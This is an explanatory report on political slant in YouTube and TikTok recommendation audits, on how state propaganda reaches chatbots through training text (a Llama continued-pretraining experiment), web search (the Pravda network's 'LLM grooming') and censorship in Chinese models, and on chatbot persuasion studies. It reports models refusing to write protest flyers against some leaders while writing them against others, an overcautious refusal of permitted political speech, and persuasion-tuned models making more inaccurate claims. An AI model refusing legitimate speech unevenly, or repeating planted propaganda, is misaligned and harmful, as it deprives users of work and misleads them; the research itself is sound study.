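The same laboratory had earlier found the opposite lean on YouTube. In *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) had 360 automated accounts watch videos from six political categories, from Far Left to Far Right, in December 2022 and January 2023. Before the accounts had watched anything, only about 3 percent of their recommendations were news or politics. Of those, 51 percent were Center, 42 percent Left and 6 percent Right.

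After watching 30 videos from one category, an account watched 30 from another, and the researchers recorded how many it took for the new category to overtake the old one in its recommendations. This took one video for an account moving from Right to Left, but it hadn't happened after 30 for an account moving from Left to Right. The algorithm pulled accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the Far Right.

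Ibrahim and colleagues compared the recommendations with a collection of 11.5 million labelled political videos and found that a larger share of the recommendations leaned left. But the comparison gave every video equal weight, and those in the Left category had the most views. That category also included late-night talk shows, so a recommender that promoted popular comedy would look left-leaning by this measure. The researchers tested one other explanation, that YouTube was avoiding misinformation on the right. They found almost no videos that matched false headlines in any category, though matching headlines is a crude way to find misinformation.

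A much larger audit found a lean to the right. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 sock puppets on 100 videos each from one of five ideological groups. To place a video on the political scale, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known liberal (L) and conservative (C) accounts those people followed:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

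If the people who shared a video followed 30 conservative accounts and 10 liberal ones, its slant is (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. This method avoids judging the content, but a conservative video that liberals share to mock it will look more liberal than it is.

The first video on the homepage matched the politics of far-right puppet accounts 65.5 percent of the time and far-left ones 58.0 percent of the time, according to *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023). As the accounts followed "up next" recommendations from video to video, right-leaning accounts became more likely to keep seeing videos from their own side, but left-leaning accounts did not.

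The 2022 version warned of "increasingly radical content", but the version published later, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, describes the increase in extremity as substantively small. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, made up at most 2.5 percent of recommendations, but more than 32 percent of the puppets came across at least one.

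Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who has studied radicalization on YouTube, told Iyer that the puppets didn't have the histories of real users and blindly followed whatever YouTube recommended. He also co-authored an experimental study designed to deal with both problems.

### Bots that copy real people

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) addresses a gap in earlier work. Records of real viewing show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Studies with sock puppets can measure what YouTube recommends, but they have no data on what a person with the same history would have chosen. The recommender's effect is the difference between what YouTube recommends and what that person would choose, so a study needs both.

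Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, records the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans. The team selected 125 stretches of 120 videos each from the panel's viewing histories. Most came from people who watched a lot of far-right content, though such people are rare in the panel, and 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist videos.

For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three, the counterfactual bots, followed only recommendations. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

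The researchers scored each video by its channel's partisanship. The average video scored 0, the SD was 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counted as far right. They then subtracted:

user preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

Suppose a person's last 60 videos average 0.15, and the bot that follows "up next" averages 0.10. The difference is 0.05, so the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended. If the bot had averaged 0.18, the difference would be −0.03, and the recommender would have been pushing the person towards more partisan videos. An ordinary sock-puppet audit would have recorded only the bot's 0.10. Because that score is above zero, it would show that YouTube recommends right-leaning videos, but not that YouTube made this person's viewing more partisan.

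In the experiment, following the recommendations led on average to less partisan viewing than people's own choices did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, or about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. The differences were small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

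The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots that had copied a far-right viewer's history switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they kept appearing for longer when the bot had watched more far-right videos beforehand.

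This is the strongest evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm pushes people to the extremes, but the experiment doesn't measure what people would watch if the recommender had never existed. People had found some of the videos in the real histories by clicking on YouTube's recommendations. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the tastes that the subtraction attributes to the user. The experiment shows that people who let YouTube choose everything from now on would see less partisan videos than if they kept to their habits.

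The results also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less extreme content. The method would be harder to use on TikTok, because a user's history there consists almost entirely of videos the algorithm recommended, while a YouTube history also includes many videos reached through searches, subscriptions or links from other websites.

### Claims that TikTok suppresses political videos

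Creators usually complain instead that a platform is hiding their videos. They call this a shadow ban, in which the platform reduces an account's audience without telling the owner.

Complaints of censorship followed TikTok's change of owners in January 2026. In response, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review and asked the state's justice department to determine whether TikTok had broken the law, according to JURIST's *California governor announces investigation into TikTok over reports of content suppression* (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal's *TikTok faces app deletions, censorship claims and glitches* reports that TikTok blamed a data-centre outage, which had temporarily shown some creators zero views on videos that people had watched.

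Creators often treat a fall in views as proof that a platform is suppressing their posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which 44 percent of people who believed a platform had shadow-banned them said they noticed it through a drop in engagement. Advocacy groups make similar comparisons on a larger scale. In a 2023 report, the Network Contagion Research Institute compared how many posts used each of sixty hashtags on TikTok and on Instagram, and interpreted the differences as signs of likely deliberate suppression. It did not adjust for the platforms' ages or audiences. Congressional testimony has included comparisons of this kind.

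### Half a million snapshots, 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay tested the claim with better data. In April 2026 they collected 556,946 hourly snapshots of the public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. They chose accounts on both sides of three subjects: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

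When the team pooled the snapshots, the difference in reach between the two sides had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if there is no real difference. By the usual standards of such research, this result would count as proof that TikTok was treating the two sides differently.

The calculation was wrong because it treated every snapshot as new evidence, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication. Suppose researchers want to know whether Democrats are taller than Republicans, and they measure two people from each party 1,000 times each. They have 4,000 measurements but still know the heights of only four people. Snapshots of a video are similarly repetitive, since its view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as at 2 p.m. The 173,050 snapshots of videos on the three subjects contained about as much information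 as 960 independent videos.

Even the videos aren't fully independent, because those from one account share its followers, language and style. One unusually popular creator can make a whole side look favoured. The researchers also selected accounts and assigned each one to a side, so the account is the right unit for this comparison. That left 31 accounts for the Trump topic, 25 for Israel and Palestine, and 11 for immigration enforcement, which is too few for a conclusion on that topic.

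When the researchers used one value per account, the difference disappeared. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random account from one side outperforms a random account from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of 0 means the sides are equal. The values for reach were between 0.06 and 0.08, so accounts from one side would have greater reach in about 54 percent of such comparisons and accounts from the other in about 46 percent. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

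To show how badly pooling can mislead, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the accounts' labels, which removes any real difference between the sides. The account-level test gave a significant result about 4 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, while the pooled test gave one 95 percent of the time.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and bigger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers first recorded the typical pro-Israel video 128 hours after it was posted, but they first recorded the typical pro-Palestinian video within an hour, before most people could have seen it.

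One difference remained at the account level. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing accounts, with deltas of about 0.5 and 0.6. Ibrahim and Girmay think creators may mistake an unusually engaged audience for a suppressed one. They acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression. If TikTok showed a clip only to a creator's most loyal fans, it would probably get more likes per view.

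Because the study covered so few accounts, its null result rules out only reach gaps with a delta above about 0.5, the level at which one side has greater reach in three out of four comparisons. The study could have missed a gap in which one side had greater reach 70 percent of the time. It also compared whole accounts, so it could have missed a rule that reduced the reach of a few posts on one subject.

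### How audits of the same platform can disagree

The audits compare different things and call different results neutral.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What neutral would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | Feeds of Democratic- and Republican-trained accounts | Mirror-image feeds | Republican skew |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, YouTube | Recommendations and a collection of labelled videos | The same political mix in both | Left-leaning skew |
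| Haroon and colleagues, YouTube | Recommendations to left- and right-trained puppets | Mirror-image recommendations | More one-sided on the right |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | Real histories and bots that follow recommendations | Bots as partisan as the users | Bots less partisan |
| Ibrahim and Girmay, TikTok | Views per follower on opposing sides | Equal reach | No large gap |

Two of the YouTube results seem to conflict, but their different baselines can explain why. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, the far-right puppets had watched only far-right videos, and the first recommendation matched their politics about two-thirds of the time. That makes the homepage strongly partisan compared with an even split, but still closer to the centre than the puppets' own viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the same move towards the centre for real users.

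The conflict between the left-leaning and right-leaning audits is harder to resolve. One sorted videos by type of channel, the other by who shared them on Twitter. One used logged-in accounts and the other did not, and YouTube personalizes recommendations differently for logged-in and logged-out users. Even within a single audit, the result can depend on which categories are compared. In the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, 78 percent of the recommendations to Left accounts after one video matched that video's category, the highest share of any group. But Far Right accounts had a higher share of matches than Far Left ones, 50 percent to 43 percent.

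The two TikTok studies can both be right as well. One dates from 2024, under ByteDance, and the other from 2026, under the new owners. They also measure different things. Suppose a clip attacking Democrats and a clip attacking Republicans each get 100,000 views, but 30,000 of the first clip's viewers are Democrats and only 10,000 of the second clip's viewers are Republicans. The view counts are equal, even though three times as many Democrats as Republicans saw an attack on their own party.

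## How government propaganda reaches people through each

Governments can influence both chatbots and video feeds, although the audits that measured slant in these products did not establish that any government had caused it. Government media can end up in the text that language models are trained on, laws can make developers restrict a model, and government websites can turn up when a chatbot searches the web. On a video platform, a government can post clips under its own name or benefit from creators who praise it.

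### Chinese state media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies, five of them about China. The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping.

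The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages that includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared documents by the five-word sequences they shared and counted a match when the similarity score reached 0.2. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would need 20 in common. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched, which is roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

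Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text from elsewhere on the web.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models memorise little of their training data, mostly text that appears in it repeatedly, so the completed phrases had probably appeared many times. This is good evidence that the training data included state-coordinated material, but a model could memorise a slogan without its political answers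 changing.

### What more propaganda does to a model

To test cause and effect, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: the scripted articles, unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English examples of how to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

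After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The comparison with unscripted news suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news about the same events.

The researchers asked each version of the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 extra web pages. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democratic country with a "people's democracy". The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the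 simplified Chinese of the articles.

This experiment shows that state-coordinated text can make a model more favourable to a government, but not how much such text has changed ChatGPT or Claude. The 80 percent figure counts how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, regardless of how much. The team also trained Llama on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text probably has the most influence, while a commercial model's training data would have them scattered among trillions of words. The team got a similar result with the newer Llama 3.1, but both problems remain.

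### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different text, so the fourth study varied the language of the question. A model that answers in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. If state media has influenced the model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, both translated into the same language, without knowing which had come from a question asked in Chinese. They picked the Chinese one as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. When AI models judged a larger set of answers, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North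 Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for the United States or Britain in either language.

The fifth study found the same gap with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The team also found that half of the political requests from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users were for text such as a school essay or work document, so a slanted answer may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

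These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. In the Llama experiment, even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favorable to the government, so part of the gap in commercial models may come from what Chinese people write themselves. But they write under censorship, which removes much of the criticism a model could have learned from.

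### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, the team chose 37 countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, where at least 70 percent of the main language's speakers live there. Government media in these countries compete with fewer foreign publications in the same language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking.

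In countries where the press was less free, the models gave more favourable answers in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but the researchers could rule out a few other explanations. The pattern held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so answers in those languages aren't simply more favorable to every government. But people who fear arrest may also praise their government online on their own, and this study can't separate their influence from that of state media.

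Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results taken together. They believe the influence on chatbots so far has been indirect and unintended. China's newspapers print government scripts for Chinese readers, and would do so even if chatbots didn't exist.

### A rerun on newer models

Most of the commercial models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. The team has since repeated three of the studies on 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, part of the project's website, all of them still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports that the newer models tend to be more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom,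 with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state-media phrases from memory, though some of that increase may come from a change in method. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The researchers looked for the phrase anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply had more chances of a match. This matters less for comparisons within each model, which still completed state-media phrases at least as often as ordinary web text.

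The rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, so its results cover only questions the models answered. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this excluded 23.8 percent of the questions in the Chinese–English test.

Comparing a model's Chinese answers with its English ones can understate its slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese in only 59 percent of comparisons, which makes it look less slanted than many American models. The gap was small because its English answers were also full of praise, including the party's phrase "whole-process people's democracy". When the team compared models with each other, DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both languages.

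### Censorship inside the model

DeepSeek's developers work under rules that American companies don't face. Since August 2023, AI services in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", pass a security assessment before the public can use them, and prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

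A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but some answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

Regulation is the most plausible reason that Chinese models refuse more often than American ones, because the gap depends so much on how sensitive the topic is. On 30 less sensitive topics, the two groups were much closer together. Decades of censorship have also removed many events from the Chinese web, so the Chinese models might just know less. If that were the main reason, they should do much better in English, but they refused only somewhat less, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference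 between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain this. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

It is less clear where in the product the censorship happens. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differently from other models, but answered questions about American politics similarly. A copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference on the Chinese topics. Some of the censorship may happen outside the model, or Amazon's version may differ in some other way. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's restrictions carried over to smaller models trained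 on its answers, which would be hard to explain if DeepSeek only filtered the output. A business that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can't assume that the model is uncensored.

Censorship can also look like caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political claims that someone could use in an influence campaign. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 percent of requests involving claims critical of China. A safety score that rewards refusals would rate the model as safer for these refusals.

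American models are also more likely to refuse to criticise some governments than others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how ten models responded to requests for flyers and poems against political leaders. At least eight of the models came from American companies. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries.

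Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi and all five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but wrote all five against President Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where criticising a foreign king is legal.

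The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause. The answers may reflect these countries' norms, absorbed from the training text, or an effort to keep the user out of prison. Advice against protesting in a restrictive country often cited the danger and seldom praised the government. Such advice would be sensible for someone in Bangkok, but it is little help to an exile in Sydney who wants a flyer.

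### The Pravda network

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up propaganda published after its training ended. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing their own. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

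In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that the Pravda network had manipulated the chatbots. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones, and not separating answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and coded the 416 responses by hand. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site.

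The researchers attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their three questions about well-known false claims, which major news outlets had already debunked, produced no citations of Pravda. All 34 responses that cited the network were to the ten narrower questions, on subjects such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Even on those ten, chatbots cited it in only about 11 percent of responses.

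Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

Both audits may be right about the questions they used. A chatbot is unlikely to draw on Pravda when asked about the war in Ukraine, but may well do so when asked about a specific, obscure rumour. The 5 percent figure comes from 13 questions on a single day, and the researchers call their study preliminary.

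However, a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will often be the only source on a story, especially one that its own side invented. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps deliberately. Still, the findings count against the more alarming idea that the network has changed how chatbots answer questions about the war in general.

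According to FDD, chatbots often send users to state media partly because it is free, while many Western newspapers charge for their articles and block AI companies' crawlers.

Campaigns can also take advantage of chatbots' dependence on what is online. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, American campaigns tried to change what chatbots said about candidates. Adam Johnson's exchange about West Virginia's Senate race suggests that chatbots might give fuller answers about candidates whose campaigns publish more. Those answers could contain ordinary voter information or propaganda, depending on what the campaigns publish.

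### Influencers who praise China

On TikTok, a government competes for attention with every other creator. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, studied how well China competes. They searched TikTok for "#China" in February 2025 from ten new accounts in American cities, and followed the results to about 23,000 accounts. Among these they identified 204 pro-China influencers, who regularly posted about the country and portrayed it positively, and compared them with 24 state media accounts.

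About 10 percent of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 percent of the state media videos. More than half of the influencers covered culture, including travel, food and humour, and fewer than a quarter covered politics. Even so, pro-China videos were rare on TikTok overall.

The researchers classified influencers by what they posted, not by who paid them. Some may work with the Chinese government, and others may like China or have noticed that pro-China videos do well. If propaganda means a message that a government arranged, a sincere travel vlogger isn't spreading it, even when the government is pleased with the videos.

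To measure persuasion, the team built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited over 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a forced group, who saw only influencer videos, only state media videos or only unrelated ones, and couldn't skip any. The rest were in a free-choice group and could skip any video. Their feeds contained either entertainment alone or entertainment mixed with influencer or state media videos. Afterwards, everyone rated China on a four-point scale and answered questions about its economy and political system.

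Influencer videos made people more favourable to China in both groups. They also improved opinions of its culture, political system and especially its economy. State media lowered favourability in the free-choice group, although the researchers had expected it to help China. The drop in the forced group was similar in size but could have been due to chance, since that group was much smaller. People who saw state media also reported more anger.

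The researchers then used the random assignment to estimate the effect of each minute watched. Simply comparing people who watched a lot with people who watched little could have been misleading, because those who already liked China might have watched more. If the influencer feed raised the average rating by 0.08 points and led people to watch 0.8 minutes of pro-China video, for example, the estimated effect would be 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.1 points per minute.

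That was the estimate for influencer videos, while each extra minute of state media lowered the rating by 0.05 points. A rise of 0.1 is equivalent to one viewer in ten moving up by one answer, for example from "somewhat unfavourable" to "somewhat favourable", while the other nine stay the same.

At the end of the study, the researchers invited participants to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen protests and condemned the Chinese government. None of the videos affected how many people clicked the link to sign. This may mean that the change in attitude was shallow, or that few people sign petitions about China whatever they have just watched.

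In the free-choice group, people watched 28 percent of the average influencer video and 27 percent of the average state media video, so holding attention doesn't explain the influencers' advantage. Content may explain more. The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, while the state media videos that did the most damage criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Because the two groups of videos differed in both content and source, the experiment can't show whether a cheerful influencer video would have failed under a state broadcaster's name.

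The researchers told participants beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, which may have made some of them suspicious. People under 30, a large part of TikTok's audience, watched less of the influencer videos than older people did (19 percent versus 32 percent). The researchers measured attitudes right after the four minutes, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day.

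### Is criticism of China harder to find on TikTok?

A platform could also help a government by hiding its critics. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), Finkelstein and colleagues searched TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for terms such as "Uyghur" and "Tiananmen" from newly created accounts. TikTok returned less material critical of the Chinese Communist Party than the other two. Its search results contained more favourable videos than critical ones, even though the critical ones drew more likes and comments. The team also surveyed Americans and found that those who spent more time on TikTok had a better opinion of China's human rights record.

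Several of the researchers belong to the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI). Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized NCRI's earlier comparison of hashtags on TikTok and Instagram for ignoring that Instagram is older. TikTok dismissed an early version of the newer research as a flawed experiment designed to reach a predetermined conclusion.

The newer study is better than the hashtag comparison because it compares what each platform returns for the same search. But new accounts that search for sensitive words don't behave like ordinary users, who mostly watch what the feed offers. TikTok's ranking also takes into account more than likes and comments. A large number of cheerful travel videos from Xinjiang could produce similar results without anyone at ByteDance hiding criticism. As for the survey, people who like China may be more comfortable using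 a Chinese app. The study gives reason to suspect that TikTok treated criticism of China differently, but it can't show that anyone ordered this.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. He had declared no campaign spending, but his videos had spread widely on TikTok.

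Romania's president then declassified intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia had run it. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

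The source of the campaign became less clear later that month. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one set of influencer videos to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many commenters named Georgescu.

Strong evidence shows that the videos reached many Romanians, but nobody has shown how many votes they changed. No comparable group of voters went without the videos, and many Romanians were already angry about prices and corruption. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, but George Simion, a nationalist who supported him, won about 41 percent in the first round before losing the runoff. The annulment may have created some of that support.

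### Source, speed, cost and detection

Propaganda is hardest to recognise when it comes from a model's training text, because the chatbot repeats it in its own words without linking to a government source. A chatbot that searches the web may cite the page it used, so a careful user can at least check who published it. On TikTok, a state broadcaster's account carries its name, but viewers can't see whether someone paid an influencer.

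Training text is also the slowest route. An article published today can affect a model's built-in knowledge only after a company trains the model on it, but it may then affect answers for as long as people use that model. A web page can reach a chatbot as soon as the chatbot's search tool finds it. Videos can spread within days, as they did in Romania, although most soon disappear from people's feeds.

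All of these methods may cost governments little. China already writes its scripted articles for domestic readers, so any influence on foreign chatbots costs it nothing extra. The Pravda network saves money by copying. Incerti and colleagues estimate that the typical pro-China influencer earns $400 to $800 a month from the videos, so a government might benefit without paying. By comparison, China set aside $6.6 billion for its overseas state media in 2009. However, a government can't control what independent influencers say.

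Researchers can watch a public video and count its views, but finding the people behind it takes a lot of work. Incerti and colleagues checked accounts by hand to find their 204 influencers, and still couldn't tell which ones had ties to the Chinese government. Anyone can test a chatbot for propaganda by asking the same question in two languages and comparing the answers, but this misses a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro that praises a government in both. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could also hide the difference between languages by internally translating every question into English, which would leave the propaganda in place.

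The same model can also use different search engines when it searches the web. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* replaces an earlier audit of chatbots' answers about Iran, which had accidentally mixed results from the models' own search tools with results from an outside tool. If researchers can make that mistake, an ordinary user is unlikely to know where an answer came from.

Developers can remove known propaganda sites from their training data, as the makers of the multilingual model TildeOpen did with the Pravda network. This works less well against text that has already spread to other sites, as China's scripted news has.

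## What conversations with chatbots do to political beliefs

A slanted answer matters politically only if it changes what someone believes or does. In most experiments on this, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In a few, the chatbot has a slant but no instruction to argue, and people use it for information or for help with a task. A large experiment published in November 2026 tested everyday use, in which people talk with a chatbot about whatever they like and it can argue politics only when that fits the conversation. Effects are largest when the chatbot openly argues its case and very small in everyday use.

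### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest set of experiments comes from Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. They moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who had disagreed at the start moved about 15 points.

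A conversation with the model moved people about 10 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them roughly 7. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

The advantage of conversation may not hold everywhere. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial American issues and found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments had a better chance of detecting a three-point gap because they were so large. The two teams largely agree on tailoring. In Britain, giving the model information about the user added less than half a point, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that chatbots will persuade people by exploiting their personal data.

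Larger models persuaded somewhat better, but training after pretraining mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power in pretraining adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could do the same without having to get past any company's safeguards.

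### Many facts, some of them false

The most persuasive conversations contained the most information. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or asking open questions and listening, were less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

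A model with web search checked 466,769 such claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue using information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate.

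However, falsehoods don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. When a model makes false claims without being told to, a plausible explanation is that it has to produce dozens of facts and runs out of good ones.

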